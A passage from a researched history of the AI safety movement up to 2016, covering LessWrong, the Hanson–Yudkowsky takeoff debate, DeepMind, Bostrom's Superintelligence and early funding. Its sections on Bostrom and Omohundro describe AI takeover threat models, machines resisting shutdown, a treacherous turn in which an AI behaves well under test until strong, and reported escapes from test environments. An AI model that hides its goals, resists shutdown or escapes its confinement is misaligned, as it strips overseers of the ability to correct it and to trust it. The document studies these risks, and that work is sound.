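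Yudkowsky moved to a new site, LessWrong, which opened in late February or early March 2009 (accounts differ). Anyone could write there, and readers voted posts and comments up or down. According to the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, he used his old posts as LessWrong's first content. Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog, though Katja Grace, Rob Wiblin and Carl Shulman joined him for a period from 2012 so that he could spend more time on a book.

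Overcoming Bias never sold advertising and nobody paid its authors to blog, but the two main authors, Hanson and Yudkowsky, had salaries. A state university employed Hanson to teach and study economics. The Singularity Institute paid Yudkowsky, so its donors in effect paid for his essays. The posts began to attract recruits years before his planned book on rationality existed. LessWrong did not have money troubles until much later.

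### What the Sequences taught

Yudkowsky wrote several hundred essays for the two blogs, most of them between 2007 and 2009. Readers call them the Sequences because he arranged them in series, to be read in order. Their central idea is that a belief is like a map, and is good to the extent that it matches the territory. A useful belief therefore tells its owner what to expect, and what not to expect. People should hold beliefs with degrees of confidence, and change that confidence by the right amount when evidence arrives. Bayes' theorem gives the right amount:

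P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E),

where H is a hypothesis and E is the evidence.

Yudkowsky had explained the theorem in an earlier tutorial with an example from medicine. Suppose that 1% of the women who attend a routine screening have breast cancer, and that the test detects 80% of cancers but also gives a false alarm to 9.6% of healthy women. A woman with a positive result then has a 7.8% chance of having cancer, though many doctors guess about 80%. Of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer and 80 of them test positive, but so do about 950 of the 9,900 healthy women, so only 80 of the roughly 1,030 positive results come from women with cancer.

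The same figures illustrate a less familiar lesson, that nobody can expect a test, on average, to move their estimate in a particular direction. Before the test, a woman has a 1% chance of cancer. She has about a 10% chance of a positive result, which would raise her estimate to 7.8%, and a 90% chance of a negative one, which would lower it to about 0.2%. Weighted by their chances, the two estimates average exactly the 1% she started with. Yudkowsky's example of someone who broke this rule was Earl Warren, then attorney general of California, who argued in 1942 that the absence of sabotage by Japanese Americans was an ominous sign that they were planning some, although if sabotage would have been evidence of a plot, its absence had to be evidence against one.

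The calculation works because doctors have counted cancers and false alarms. Nobody has such counts for superintelligent machines, so two people can apply the theorem correctly and still reach very different conclusions. Hanson had studied disagreement before he and Yudkowsky spent years disagreeing in public. The mathematician Robert Aumann had proved in 1976 that two perfectly rational people who start with the same assumptions, and know each other's opinions, cannot go on disagreeing. Hanson had published several papers on what this implies for ordinary people, including "Are Disagreements Honest?", written with the economist Tyler Cowen.

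### Hanson's career and what tenure allowed

Hanson came to economics late. His CV, *Robin D. Hanson*, lists a degree in physics in 1981 and master's degrees in physics and the philosophy of science in 1984. He spent five years at Lockheed and four at NASA, and advised Xanadu, a company trying to build a worldwide hypertext system before the web. His CV dates his Caltech doctorate to 1998, although George Mason University's *Robin D Hanson* gives 1997.

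Hanson specialised in prediction markets, the betting markets he had described to the Extropians. From 2001 to 2003 he helped design the Policy Analysis Market for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It would have let traders bet on political and military events in the Middle East. In July 2003 two senators denounced it as gambling on terrorism, and the Pentagon cancelled it almost at once. In a memoir on the website Midas Oracle, Hanson recalls that the scandal tipped the decision on his tenure in his favour in 2005, because "my colleagues liked my being denounced by Senators." IARPA, the equivalent agency for American intelligence, paid for more markets that Hanson helped design between 2010 and 2015.

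Hanson credits tenure with letting him keep a varied research agenda and start blogging. His colleagues at FHI had short contracts, so they had to keep their work recognisable to other academics. Without risking his salary, Hanson could write about useless medicine, alien civilisations and copied brains, and tell the people who worried most about AI that they were wrong.

But tenure did not give Hanson extra time or an assistant. In June 2016 Open Philanthropy, by then a large funder of AI safety, recommended a three-year grant for him to study a future in which AI develops as software gradually accumulates and no single group controls it. George Mason University budgeted $264,525 for the work in its *Proposal Budget Summary*, including about $230,000 for staff and $24,000 for the university's overheads. Open Philanthropy added $12,910 in 2017 because the university had raised its charge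 for releasing him from teaching, bringing the total to $277,435.

Open Philanthropy's *George Mason University — Research into Future Artificial Intelligence Scenarios* explains that Hanson had planned to turn to other research if he did not get the money. The funder did not consider his scenario the most likely one, but wanted someone to work it out in detail. Hanson's right to disagree was already protected by tenure, and the grant paid for time to develop his view, even though the foundation took the opposite view seriously. Hanson and the foundation both hoped for a book. His CV, which runs to 2022, lists none on the subject, but it includes a 2020 paper with Keller Scholl that tested whether a revolution in automation was under way.

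### Hanson's forecast of explosive growth

Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed their 1998 argument on Overcoming Bias between June and December 2008. Shulman and the economist James Miller contributed guest posts, and MIRI published the whole exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for an explosion of ability in a single machine. Both men expected intelligent machines to speed up economic growth enormously, but they disagreed about whether one machine could leave the rest of the world behind.

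Hanson based his view on economic history. *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum in June 2008, describes growth as a series of eras. Within each era the human economy doubled at a fairly steady rate, then switched quite suddenly to a much faster one.

| Era | Time to double | Speed-up over the previous era | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | about 250,000 years | – | 9 |
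| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times | 7 |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60 times | 10 by 2008 |

Hanson wrote that if another switch brought a similar speed-up, the world economy's doubling time would fall to between a week and a month. His own figures give somewhat longer times, from about three weeks (15 years divided by 250) to three months (15 years divided by 60). The pattern rests on only two switches, and the figure for hunters comes from a rough estimate that their numbers grew from 10,000 to 4 million in two million years.

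Hanson thought that only a machine that replaced human labour could cause such a switch. About two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so such a machine would affect the whole economy, whereas even spectacular progress in manufacturing would affect less than a tenth of the American economy. His favoured candidate was still the emulated brain. It would not have to be cleverer than a person, because a factory could produce workers far faster than parents can raise them. Wages might collapse, as in his 1994 article, but anyone who owned land or shares would grow richer as fast as the economy grew.

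### Yudkowsky's case for a sudden takeoff

Yudkowsky thought Hanson was plotting the wrong trend. He distinguished between whatever does the designing and whatever it designs. Natural selection designed cats without being improved by them. Human brains invented writing, science and computers, but the people who use them have much the same brains as the first farmers. Throughout history, the designer has stayed almost constant while its products improved. He argued that an AI able to rewrite its own program would be both designer and product, so every improvement to the product would also improve the designer.

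He compared the difference to what an investor does with the interest on a bond. If the investor spends it, the total received grows in a straight line, y = mt. If the investor buys more bonds with it, growth depends on the amount already there:

dy/dt = my, so y = e^(mt) for an investor who starts with one unit.

Self-improvement could be faster still. If engineers double the speed of computers every 18 months, and are themselves programs running on those computers, the first doubling takes 18 months, the second 9 and the third 4.5. The total stays under 36 months, however many doublings there are. Yudkowsky wrote a version of this as dy/dt = e^y, whose solution, y = −ln(C − t), reaches infinity at time C, though he did not expect anything infinite to happen. He argued that a process that feeds on itself in this way will probably either fizzle out or explode, just as a nuclear pile behaves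 quite differently when each neutron releases 1.0006 others instead of 0.9994. Steady growth would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he thought unlikely.

Yudkowsky drew on evolution to argue that returns would not diminish too quickly. A human brain is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and the two species share most of their DNA, but only humans build cities. Evolution did not need exponentially more time for each step towards human intelligence. He also argued that an AI could grow in ways that a brain cannot, and might take over thousands of badly protected computers in minutes. Hanson found it absurd that a machine could go from obscurity to ruling the world in a week. Yudkowsky replied that in a week a computer chip can carry out 10¹⁵ operations one after another, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second. By "fast" he meant "weeks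 or hours rather than years or decades".

### Hanson's case for spread-out growth

Hanson asked readers to imagine that a company called UberTool wanted them to invest in it. It planned to make tools that improved its other tools, keep them all secret, and emerge only when it was ready to take over most of the world's industries. Few people would believe this plan, but Hanson pointed out that Douglas Engelbart had tried something close to it. Engelbart understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computers, and by 1968 his team was demonstrating the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. The team was years ahead of everyone else, but it never became radically more productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. In Hanson's view, useful tools require thousands of small insights from a large community of users as well as a few brilliant ones.

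He applied the same reasoning to minds. If intelligence depended on a few deep design principles (architecture, as he called it), a small team might find them and pull ahead. If it depended mostly on accumulated knowledge and skills (content), developers would all borrow from one another. He calculated that even twenty great insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would improve it only about a million times (2²⁰), and he thought conquering the world from a basement would take far more. Anyone can derive an explosion from equations by choosing two things that speed each other up and ignoring everything else, but real economies are full of such loops, and they usually add up to steady growth.

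Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how to reason about an unprecedented event. Hanson trusted ideas that economists had tested on many other cases, and objected that Yudkowsky had invented his own. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson treated each future machine as a sealed box, much like a human worker but cheaper, and never considered what would happen if someone opened it and made the brain bigger. *Foom Debate, Again* includes his later complaint that "there's an unlimited number of possible analogies and reference classes", and that everyone picks a different one.

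If one machine will take over, the only sensible policy is to get its goals right beforehand, but if thousands develop together, laws and property rights may be enough to protect humans. Hanson argued that the machines would need these institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and wouldn't put them at risk by exterminating humans. Yudkowsky replied that the machines could easily agree to exclude the slow and defenceless humans and keep the rules for one another. His objection has some historical support, since colonial settlers respected one another's land deeds while they took land from the people already living on it.

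Hanson and Yudkowsky held a live debate in June 2011 at Jane Street, a trading firm in New York. Hanson counted the change in the audience's votes as a win for his side, but added in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* that contrarians usually win such debates. He still held his view in April 2016, when he spoke to Holden Karnofsky. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* (2016), he now stressed that the brain seems to contain many different modules, so improving one does little for the whole. He also thought an AI would have to trade with others to get what it wanted, and that its trading partners would learn to copy it.

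### How the predictions have fared

The 2023 essay *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* compared the two men's predictions with later events and judged that Hanson had done slightly better. AI has advanced a lot since, but most of the essay's judgments still hold.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Favoured by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which comes first, AI or emulated brains? | AI | Emulations, by a small margin | Yudkowsky |
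| Is Cyc, a huge database of hand-written facts, a good route to AI? | No | Quite possibly | Yudkowsky |
| Does AI need enormous computing power? | A desktop computer of 2008 might do | Yes | Hanson |
| Can rival projects use each other's advances? | Hardly | Yes, as designs become more alike | Hanson |
| Does AI need the knowledge that people have accumulated? | A good design can replace most of it | Yes, it is the main ingredient | Mostly Hanson |
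| Can one system do many kinds of work? | Yes | Only after separate progress in many skills | Yudkowsky |

The result on computing power is the clearest. From 2012, researchers made much of their progress by running fairly old methods on far more hardware. According to the essay, the computing power used by the largest projects doubled about every six months until 2020, a 65,000-fold increase in eight years. Someone who believed Yudkowsky in 2008 would not have expected this.

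Whether AI projects can share improvements matters more to the debate, because the case for a local explosion depended on improvements staying within the project that made them. Yudkowsky saw the AI projects of his day as too different in design to share anything. Hanson predicted that the designs would converge, as those of cars and aeroplanes had. Most leading systems now use variations on a single design, the transformer, so an idea that helps one company usually helps the others. Several companies have built systems of similar ability, and rivals often catch up within months.

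The importance of human knowledge is less certain. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any human without studying a single human game, and Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his view. Hanson replied that he had always expected rapid progress in narrow tasks. The most general systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which supports Hanson. But each of them uses one network to write programs, prove theorems and translate poetry. This fits badly with his picture of intelligence as a collection of separate skills. Yudkowsky has said that simple designs turned out to generalise even better than he had argued. According to the essay, he never clearly predicted this during the debate, so he deserves less credit for it than for his view of Cyc.

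Neither Yudkowsky's intelligence explosion nor Hanson's economic one has happened. No machine has gone from obscurity to world domination in a week, and the world economy does not double every few months. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, whose theory allowed for a long period below the threshold in which little seems to happen. The loop he described, in which AI improves AI, is also no longer hypothetical, since AI systems now write most of the code at the leading companies and do a growing share of their research. People still choose most of the problems, and experiments still have to wait for chips. If those limits disappear and one company's lead grows from months to years, Yudkowsky will have been right about the main question despite being wrong about several smaller ones, but Hanson will have been right about it if rivals keep pace while everything speeds up.

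### The people the blogs attracted

The blogs gave people with no connection to the Singularity Institute a place to do serious work. Wei Dai, a programmer who had proposed a form of digital money ten years before Bitcoin, posted his ideas on decision theory to LessWrong in 2009. He asked how a program should choose when other copies of it are making the same choice, and suggested that it pick the best overall policy instead of the best single act. MIRI's researchers later built on the idea. Paul Christiano discovered AI alignment as a student, wrote about it online, and became one of the field's most influential researchers. Katja Grace went on to run AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers about their forecasts.

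Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, joined LessWrong soon after it opened and became its second most popular writer, behind Yudkowsky. In 2013 he started his own blog, Slate Star Codex, which reached many readers who had no interest in AI. None of these four needed a job at the institute to begin. They could post an argument, and strangers would point out its flaws within hours. Commenting takes spare time and confidence, though, and the site mostly attracted young men who worked with computers.

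Yudkowsky reached a much larger audience with a novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which he published free online, one chapter at a time, from 2010 to 2015. In his version, a scientist raises Harry, who tries to investigate magic by experiment. On the train to school, Harry gives Hermione a puzzle from a famous psychology experiment. The numbers 2, 4, 6 obey a secret rule, and she may test other sets of three before she guesses what it is. She tests only sets that fit her first idea, so she never discovers that any three rising numbers will do. The scene repeats, in a form that teenagers might enjoy, the lesson of the Sequences that people should look for evidence that would prove them wrong.

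In the community's own surveys, many members said they had found LessWrong through the novel. The surveys reached only people who stayed, so they don't show what share of the novel's readers joined. But the novel cost donors nothing beyond Yudkowsky's salary, and few charities have found a cheaper way to interest mathematically gifted teenagers in their cause.

### The Center for Applied Rationality

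By 2012 many of the early bloggers had moved on. In Alexander's account, which the wiki page *Overcoming Bias* reproduces, some went to work on AI and others joined effective altruism, while a few stayed to complete the original project of making people more rational. Those who stayed founded CFAR, with Julia Galef, a writer and podcast host, as its first president.

CFAR ran residential workshops of about four days, where instructors taught habits that participants could practise. In one exercise, people imagined that a plan of theirs had failed, asked themselves what had gone wrong, and changed the plan until failure would surprise them. In another, they tied an intention to a specific moment, such as putting on running shoes as soon as the kettle went on. Psychologists had tested this second technique in dozens of experiments and generally found that it helped people do what they intended.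 Those experiments don't establish that the workshops as a whole improved anyone's judgement.

The best-known evidence about the workshops comes from a study that CFAR published in 2015. CFAR asked participants the same questions before a workshop and about a year afterwards. On average they reported modest gains, including greater life satisfaction and more confidence that they could get things done. But the study had no comparison group. People often sign up for a course when they are unhappy or stuck, and many of them would have felt better a year later anyway. Participants had also paid for the workshop or received a scholarship, and might have wanted to believe that it had worked. A convincing test would require admitting applicants at random and having the rest wait a year, with enough people in each group to detect a modest effect. It would also need a measure other than participants'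 own opinions, such as the accuracy of their forecasts.

In late 2016 CFAR announced that it would concentrate on people who might reduce existential risk, especially from AI. Donors could then judge it by how many of its alumni went to work on AI safety, which is easier to measure than good judgement. But it is hard to know how many of them did so because of a workshop, since people who set aside four days to think about their lives may already be planning to change careers.

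## 2010 to 2016: DeepMind, "Superintelligence" and the first large donations

The Singularity Summit and Yudkowsky's essays brought together people who wanted to build a superintelligent machine and people who could pay for one. DeepMind was the first company to benefit. Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in 2010 to create artificial general intelligence.

### Legg, Hassabis and Thiel

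Legg, a computer scientist from New Zealand, had been in contact with the Singularity Institute for years, and its Canadian branch had given him a $10,000 prize. With his doctoral supervisor, Marcus Hutter, he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned the definition into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here V(π, μ) is the expected score of an agent π in an environment μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest computer program that describes μ. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate, and simpler ones count for more. A program that plays perfect chess and does nothing else gets a very low total. Nobody can calculate the total exactly, but it gave Legg the goal of a single program that learns many tasks. DeepMind's first famous program learned to play dozens of Atari video games from the screen and the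 score.

In 2011 Legg told an interviewer that human-level AI had an even chance of arriving by 2028, and that it worried him more than any other risk of the century. The interviewer asked whether researchers should first work out how to make such a machine provably friendly, and Legg said they could hardly make it safe before they knew how it would work. Yudkowsky concluded from the same ignorance that nobody should build the machine yet.

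Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and video game designer before he met Legg at University College London. When he tried to raise money for an earlier company in the late 1990s, a London financier offered him a job as a currency trader. To raise money for DeepMind, he and Legg went to the 2010 Singularity Summit in San Francisco. Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky there, and Yudkowsky introduced them both to Peter Thiel, according to *Book Review*, a Millicosm newsletter essay on Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis.

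Thiel was a strong chess player, so Hassabis talked to him about the bishop and the knight, which have the same value but very different strengths. Thiel asked to hear more. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion* (2023) places the conversation at a party in Thiel's house. Mallaby, speaking in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, places it at the conference and says Hassabis made the real pitch at the house the next day. Mallaby also says that Thiel paid about $2 million for half the company, and that Hassabis had nobody else to ask. Yudkowsky, who had stopped trying to write his own AI because he thought it was too dangerous, had helped DeepMind find its first investor.

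### Tallinn's reasons, and the case against them

Jaan Tallinn became interested in AI safety through Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias, which he found around 2008. He wrote software to put the posts in order, then emailed Yudkowsky. The two talked for four hours in a restaurant at San Francisco airport in March 2009. Two years later, in an exchange that GiveWell published, Tallinn put the chance of humanity dying in an AI disaster in double digits. He said the world needed many more safety-conscious research groups, "be they commercial or not."

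Jaan Tallinn did not take part in DeepMind's first funding round, but his investment fund joined the next two and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company. He also sat on its board. He said in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023) that he made such investments to "displace money that doesn't care". He told the podcast Manifold that he also wanted a voice inside the companies, and that he kept his stakes small to avoid speeding them up.

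Tallinn's money may still speed the companies up, depending on how much other investors have offered. Suppose a company wants £10 million and other investors have offered £15 million. If Tallinn invests £1 million, he replaces £1 million of someone else's money and the company raises the same total. But if the others have offered only £9 million, his £1 million pays for engineers the company could not otherwise have hired.

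DeepMind was often in the second position. Thiel displaced no other investor in 2010, by Mallaby's account, and he stopped investing in late 2012. *Book review*, a LessWrong essay on the same biography, says he stopped because of the price and because he felt AI had become too mainstream. It also says that DeepMind sold itself to Google partly because raising money had become so uncomfortable. Tallinn's small stake probably changed little either way. Its size also limited the good it could have done, since an owner of 1 per cent can't stop anything, though a director can at least ask questions.

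Dario Amodei, a physicist who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, raised a broader doubt during Tallinn's call with Karnofsky in May 2011. Tallinn had compared safety work to defusing a bomb. Amodei replied that nobody knew what the bomb looked like, or whether there was one, and that attempts to defuse it might be the actions most likely to set it off. Tallinn has since moved closer to this view. He told Semafor that "Plan A failed", because the companies he had backed shared his fears in private but avoided acting on them in public. He also told Manifold that almost every advance in safety soon makes AI more capable as well. One example is training a system on people's ratings of its answers. Ough notes that Jan Leike, who had worked at FHI, helped to create this method, and that every major language model now depends on it.

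### How a chapter became a book

Nick Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009. Sandberg says the chapter on AI soon got out of hand because the problem was deeper than Bostrom had expected. Bostrom eventually dropped the other chapters. FHI gave an early manuscript to attendees of its January 2011 conference on AI, where Hassabis spoke about his new company. Oxford University Press published the book in 2014 as *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*.

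Most of the ideas in "Superintelligence" had already appeared on mailing lists, in blog posts or in papers by Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Hanson and others. Bostrom combined them into one argument, written in careful academic prose.

**A machine may improve very fast.** Bostrom wrote the rate of improvement as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Once the system does most of the work of improving itself, it enters the feedback loop that Yudkowsky described in his debate with Hanson. In these terms, Hanson was in effect arguing that recalcitrance would rise or that rivals would share the gains.

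**The first project may get a decisive strategic advantage.** Bostrom used this term for a lead big enough to let a project take complete control of the world. How much a lead matters depends mostly on how long the takeoff to superintelligence lasts. If it lasts ten years, a rival six months behind can still compete, but if it lasts a week, the first project will finish before the rival's takeoff begins.

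**Intelligence does not guarantee good goals.** Bostrom's orthogonality thesis generalised the point he had made in 1998 with his park benches: almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Legg's formula illustrates this, since it measures how well an agent scores, whatever the points are for. Stuart Armstrong defended the thesis in a separate paper, arguing that anyone who denies it must explain why nobody could build an efficient machine with a given goal, even on purpose.

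**Very different goals call for the same means.** Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, had made this point in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) with the example of a robot that only wants to play good chess. The robot will resist being switched off, because then it couldn't play. It would play better with more computers, so it has a reason to break into other people's. It will also protect its goal, for the same reason that Yudkowsky's Gandhi refuses the pill. He added that a capable machine will tend to remove inconsistencies from its preferences, because they waste resources. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, it will keep spending resources to switch from C to B, from B to A, and from A back to C.

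Bostrom called his version instrumental convergence. He argued that surviving, keeping the same goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources are useful for nearly any purpose, so an observer can predict something about a superintelligence without knowing its purpose. The argument does not depend on machines having urges, and it has exceptions, such as a machine whose purpose is to be switched off.

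**Tests may not reveal the danger.** A weak machine with bad goals has a reason to behave well, because its makers would otherwise repair it. It may cooperate for years, until it is strong enough to stop cooperating. Bostrom called this change the treacherous turn, and the possibility of it makes a long record of good behaviour much less reassuring.

If all five claims are true, by default the first superintelligence takes control and uses the world's resources, including those that people need to live, for a purpose of no value to them. Bostrom called the task of preventing this the control problem. The machine's makers can limit what it can do, by confining it or fitting tripwires, but he expected such limits to fail eventually against a machine cleverer than its makers. They can also shape its goals, but these are hard to specify in a list of instructions. For example, a machine told to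 make people smile could paralyse their faces into permanent grins. Bostrom therefore leaned towards indirect methods, such as Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition, in which the machine works out what people would want.

### What critics answered

Many AI researchers thought the subject premature. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, asked fellows of the main American AI society when superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 who replied, none expected it within ten years, 7.5 per cent said 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent said more than 25, and a quarter said never. Etzioni concluded that experts were not worried, though he had not asked them whether superintelligence would be dangerous. Bostrom had written in the preface to "Superintelligence" that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being near, and many of the forecasts Etzioni collected now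 look too late.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, proposed a solution to the control problem in a 2015 review of Bostrom's book. Programmers would pick a group of admirable people who are dead, so that the machine can't manipulate them, and tell it to do nothing that they would seriously have disapproved of. Davis argued that a superintelligence would understand this instruction because it would have read their biographies. Bostrom had already given an answer in the book. A machine that paralyses people's faces to make them smile may know that its makers meant something else, but its goal is the one they wrote, and they did not write "do what we meant".

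The weakest point is the step from the third claim to the conclusion. Orthogonality is a claim about which minds are possible, and doesn't show which ones engineers will make. Engineers could build a car that turns left whenever the driver steers right, for example, but no one worries that they will. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, developed this criticism in talks and interviews between 2018 and 2020. He objected that the classic arguments treat ability and goals as separate parts, as if programmers would first build a brilliant mind and then insert a goal, probably a wrong one. In practice, the same training produces both, and a system that misunderstands what people want is usually not useful enough to release. If progress is also gradual, engineers will see many small failures of control before a large one.

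Bostrom's book argued that a hurried team would probably give an AI a simple and pointless goal, such as counting the digits of pi, because such a goal is far easier to program than human happiness. This argument has aged badly, because language models learn from human writing, and it proved easier to make one discuss happiness sensibly than to make it count reliably. Bostrom has since said that he did not foresee how humanlike these systems would be.

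Other parts of the argument have held up better. Tallinn pointed out on Manifold in April 2026 that AIs had already escaped from their test environments several times. These systems understand very well what a test environment is for, so their escapes illustrate the gap between understanding and caring that Bostrom's answer to Davis relies on. The escapes do not establish that a more capable system would try to take over the world. After Garfinkel's criticism, disaster can no longer be presumed, but it remains a serious possibility. That is enough to justify research, though hardly enough to justify confidence in either outcome.

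### Puerto Rico and Musk's $10 million

Readers in Silicon Valley were quicker to accept the book than philosophers or computer scientists. Bill Gates recommended it, and Sam Altman, the new head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it the best thing he had seen on the subject. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, tweeted in August 2014 that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

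Tallinn, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and three others had founded a charity, the Future of Life Institute, in Boston that spring. In January 2015 it brought AI researchers, company leaders and people from the older safety groups to a hotel in Puerto Rico, and kept journalists out. Afterwards it published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". DeepMind's founders signed it, as did Yann LeCun, Facebook's head of AI research, who thought fears of superintelligence were greatly exaggerated. A few days later Musk gave the institute $10 million for research, which Ough calls the first major funding for AI safety.

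Almost 300 teams applied. On 1 July 2015 the institute announced 37 grants of between $20,000 and $1.5 million, worth about $7 million in total. Open Philanthropy had added about $1.2 million to Musk's money. Some recipients were old acquaintances, and others had never worked on the subject.

| Recipient | Purpose | Approximate grant |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, Oxford | A research centre on AI policy, joint with Cambridge | $1,500,000 |
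| Stuart Russell, Berkeley | Machines that learn human values | $343,000 |
| Benja Fallenstein, MIRI | The theory of aligning a superintelligence | $250,000 |
| Owain Evans, Oxford | Inferring what people want from their inconsistent choices | $227,000 |
| Thomas Dietterich, Oregon State | Systems that notice when a situation is unfamiliar | $200,000 |
| Anna Salamon, CFAR | Reasoning workshops for AI researchers | $112,000 |
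| Paul Christiano, Berkeley | Human oversight of AI decisions | $50,000 |
| Katja Grace, AI Impacts | Forecasts of AI progress | $49,000 |

By Sandberg's count, FHI researchers received $1.8 million, about a quarter of the total and more than FHI had raised from private donors in its first ten years. FHI, MIRI, CFAR, Christiano and Grace, who had worked on the problem before it was respectable, together received roughly a third. Most of the rest went to university computer scientists, along with some lawyers and economists, often for work on the faults of present-day systems. Academics could accept this money even if they thought superintelligence was nonsense. The institute's grants made the field much larger, but a smaller share of its work concerned the danger from superintelligence that had frightened Musk.

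### Why Russell and other academics joined

The most important recruit was Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. The first edition, in 1995, already had a section on what would happen if the field succeeded. Russell gave the keynote at an FHI-hosted conference in Oxford in September 2013, and in spring 2014 he published a warning with Tegmark and the physicists Stephen Hawking and Frank Wilczek.

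Russell's reasons came from a flaw he saw in how his own field defined its goal. AI researchers had always built machines by giving them an objective and making them better at achieving it. Wiener had pointed out in 1960 that this is dangerous when the objective is slightly wrong, and the better the machine becomes, the more damage the error does. Russell argued that AI researchers should treat control as part of the job, just as nuclear fusion researchers treat containing the reaction as part of theirs.

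His alternative was a machine designed to be uncertain about what people want. He and three Berkeley colleagues, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, worked out a small example in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). A robot doesn't know the value, U, that an action would have for its owner. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and let the owner decide. A sensible owner will allow the action only if U is positive, so letting the owner decide has an expected value of E[max(U, 0)], which is at least as high as for either other choice.

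Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the action is worth 10 and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. Waiting has an expected value of 6, because the owner will block the action if it is bad. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone without the compensation that Armstrong's scheme requires. But this reason disappears if the robot becomes certain about U and weakens if the owner often makes mistakes, so a confident robot with an unreliable owner would still ignore him.

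An argument like this could be submitted to an ordinary AI conference, where reviewers could check the proof without needing an opinion on the end of the world. Sandberg writes that FHI's staff had begun submitting papers to such conferences because AI practitioners doubted that there was any science in AI safety. It had also become harder to dismiss the question of what would happen if AI succeeded. Computers had learned to recognise photographs and play video games, and Google had paid £400 million for DeepMind.

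### From DeepMind to OpenAI

Musk had met Hassabis through Thiel, who had invested in both men's companies. According to Mallaby, Musk said that his rockets were the most important project in the world, because people could escape to Mars if something went wrong on Earth. Hassabis answered that a hostile AI would follow them. Musk thought for a while and decided he wanted to work on AI as well.

Musk put some money into DeepMind and boasted about it to Larry Page, a founder of Google, which may have helped prompt Google to pursue the company. Musk then tried to buy DeepMind. Hassabis chose Google in January 2014, mainly because it had the computers he needed. He had already turned down a larger offer from Facebook after a dinner at which Mark Zuckerberg seemed as excited about 3D printing as about AI. After the sale, Musk feared that Page would control the first superintelligence. Page had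 called him a "speciesist" at a party for caring whether machines replaced humanity.

Hassabis's own plan for safety was to gather the best researchers in one team, build a comfortable lead over everyone else, and then slow down and use the extra time to make the technology safe. In 2015 he invited Musk and Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, to a meeting of DeepMind's safety board at SpaceX. According to the LessWrong review, Hassabis felt betrayed when they helped found a competitor after hearing DeepMind's plans.

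Altman had suggested the competitor in a May 2015 email to Musk, which became public in their later lawsuit. He wrote that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first." OpenAI opened that December as a nonprofit laboratory that promised to share its research for everyone's benefit. Ilya Sutskever left Google to become its research director.

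Scott Alexander objected on Slate Star Codex within days. He argued that if superintelligence was as dangerous as Musk believed, giving everyone the designs would help the least careful people most. Bostrom similarly warned in a paper that openness could make the race closer and leave the leader less time for precautions. His earlier model of an AI race, built with Armstrong and Shulman, also suggested that OpenAI would increase the danger, because it added a team to the race.

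Tallinn now says that Hassabis's plan stopped working once OpenAI existed, because no company could slow down without dropping out of the race. He gives OpenAI a little too much of the blame. Facebook had opened its own AI laboratory in 2013, and Google had a second one that competed with DeepMind for staff and computers, so DeepMind's lead was never as safe as the plan required. Still, two of OpenAI's founders had taken up the subject partly because of *Superintelligence*, and they concluded from it that they should build superintelligent AI first.

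OpenAI's backers, who included Musk, Hoffman and Thiel, announced pledges of $1 billion. OpenAI later said its nonprofit had received less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors. The combined amount was still almost twenty times what the Future of Life Institute had divided among 37 teams shortly before the pledges.

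## 2016 to 2021: one foundation becomes the main funder

By 2021 Open Philanthropy was paying for much of the work at MIRI, FHI and Stuart Russell's new centre at Berkeley. The foundation's money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Holden Karnofsky, who in 2012 had advised donors not to support the Singularity Institute, led the foundation's work on AI. Open Philanthropy had begun in 2011 as GiveWell Labs, a project inside GiveWell for causes that lacked the kind of evidence that exists for malaria nets.

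### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky was sceptical in 2012 largely because he assumed that experts knew strong counterarguments to the institute's arguments and had not bothered to publish them. He assumed this because hardly any computer scientists endorsed the institute's arguments. He thought his own distinction between tools and agents was probably one of these counterarguments.

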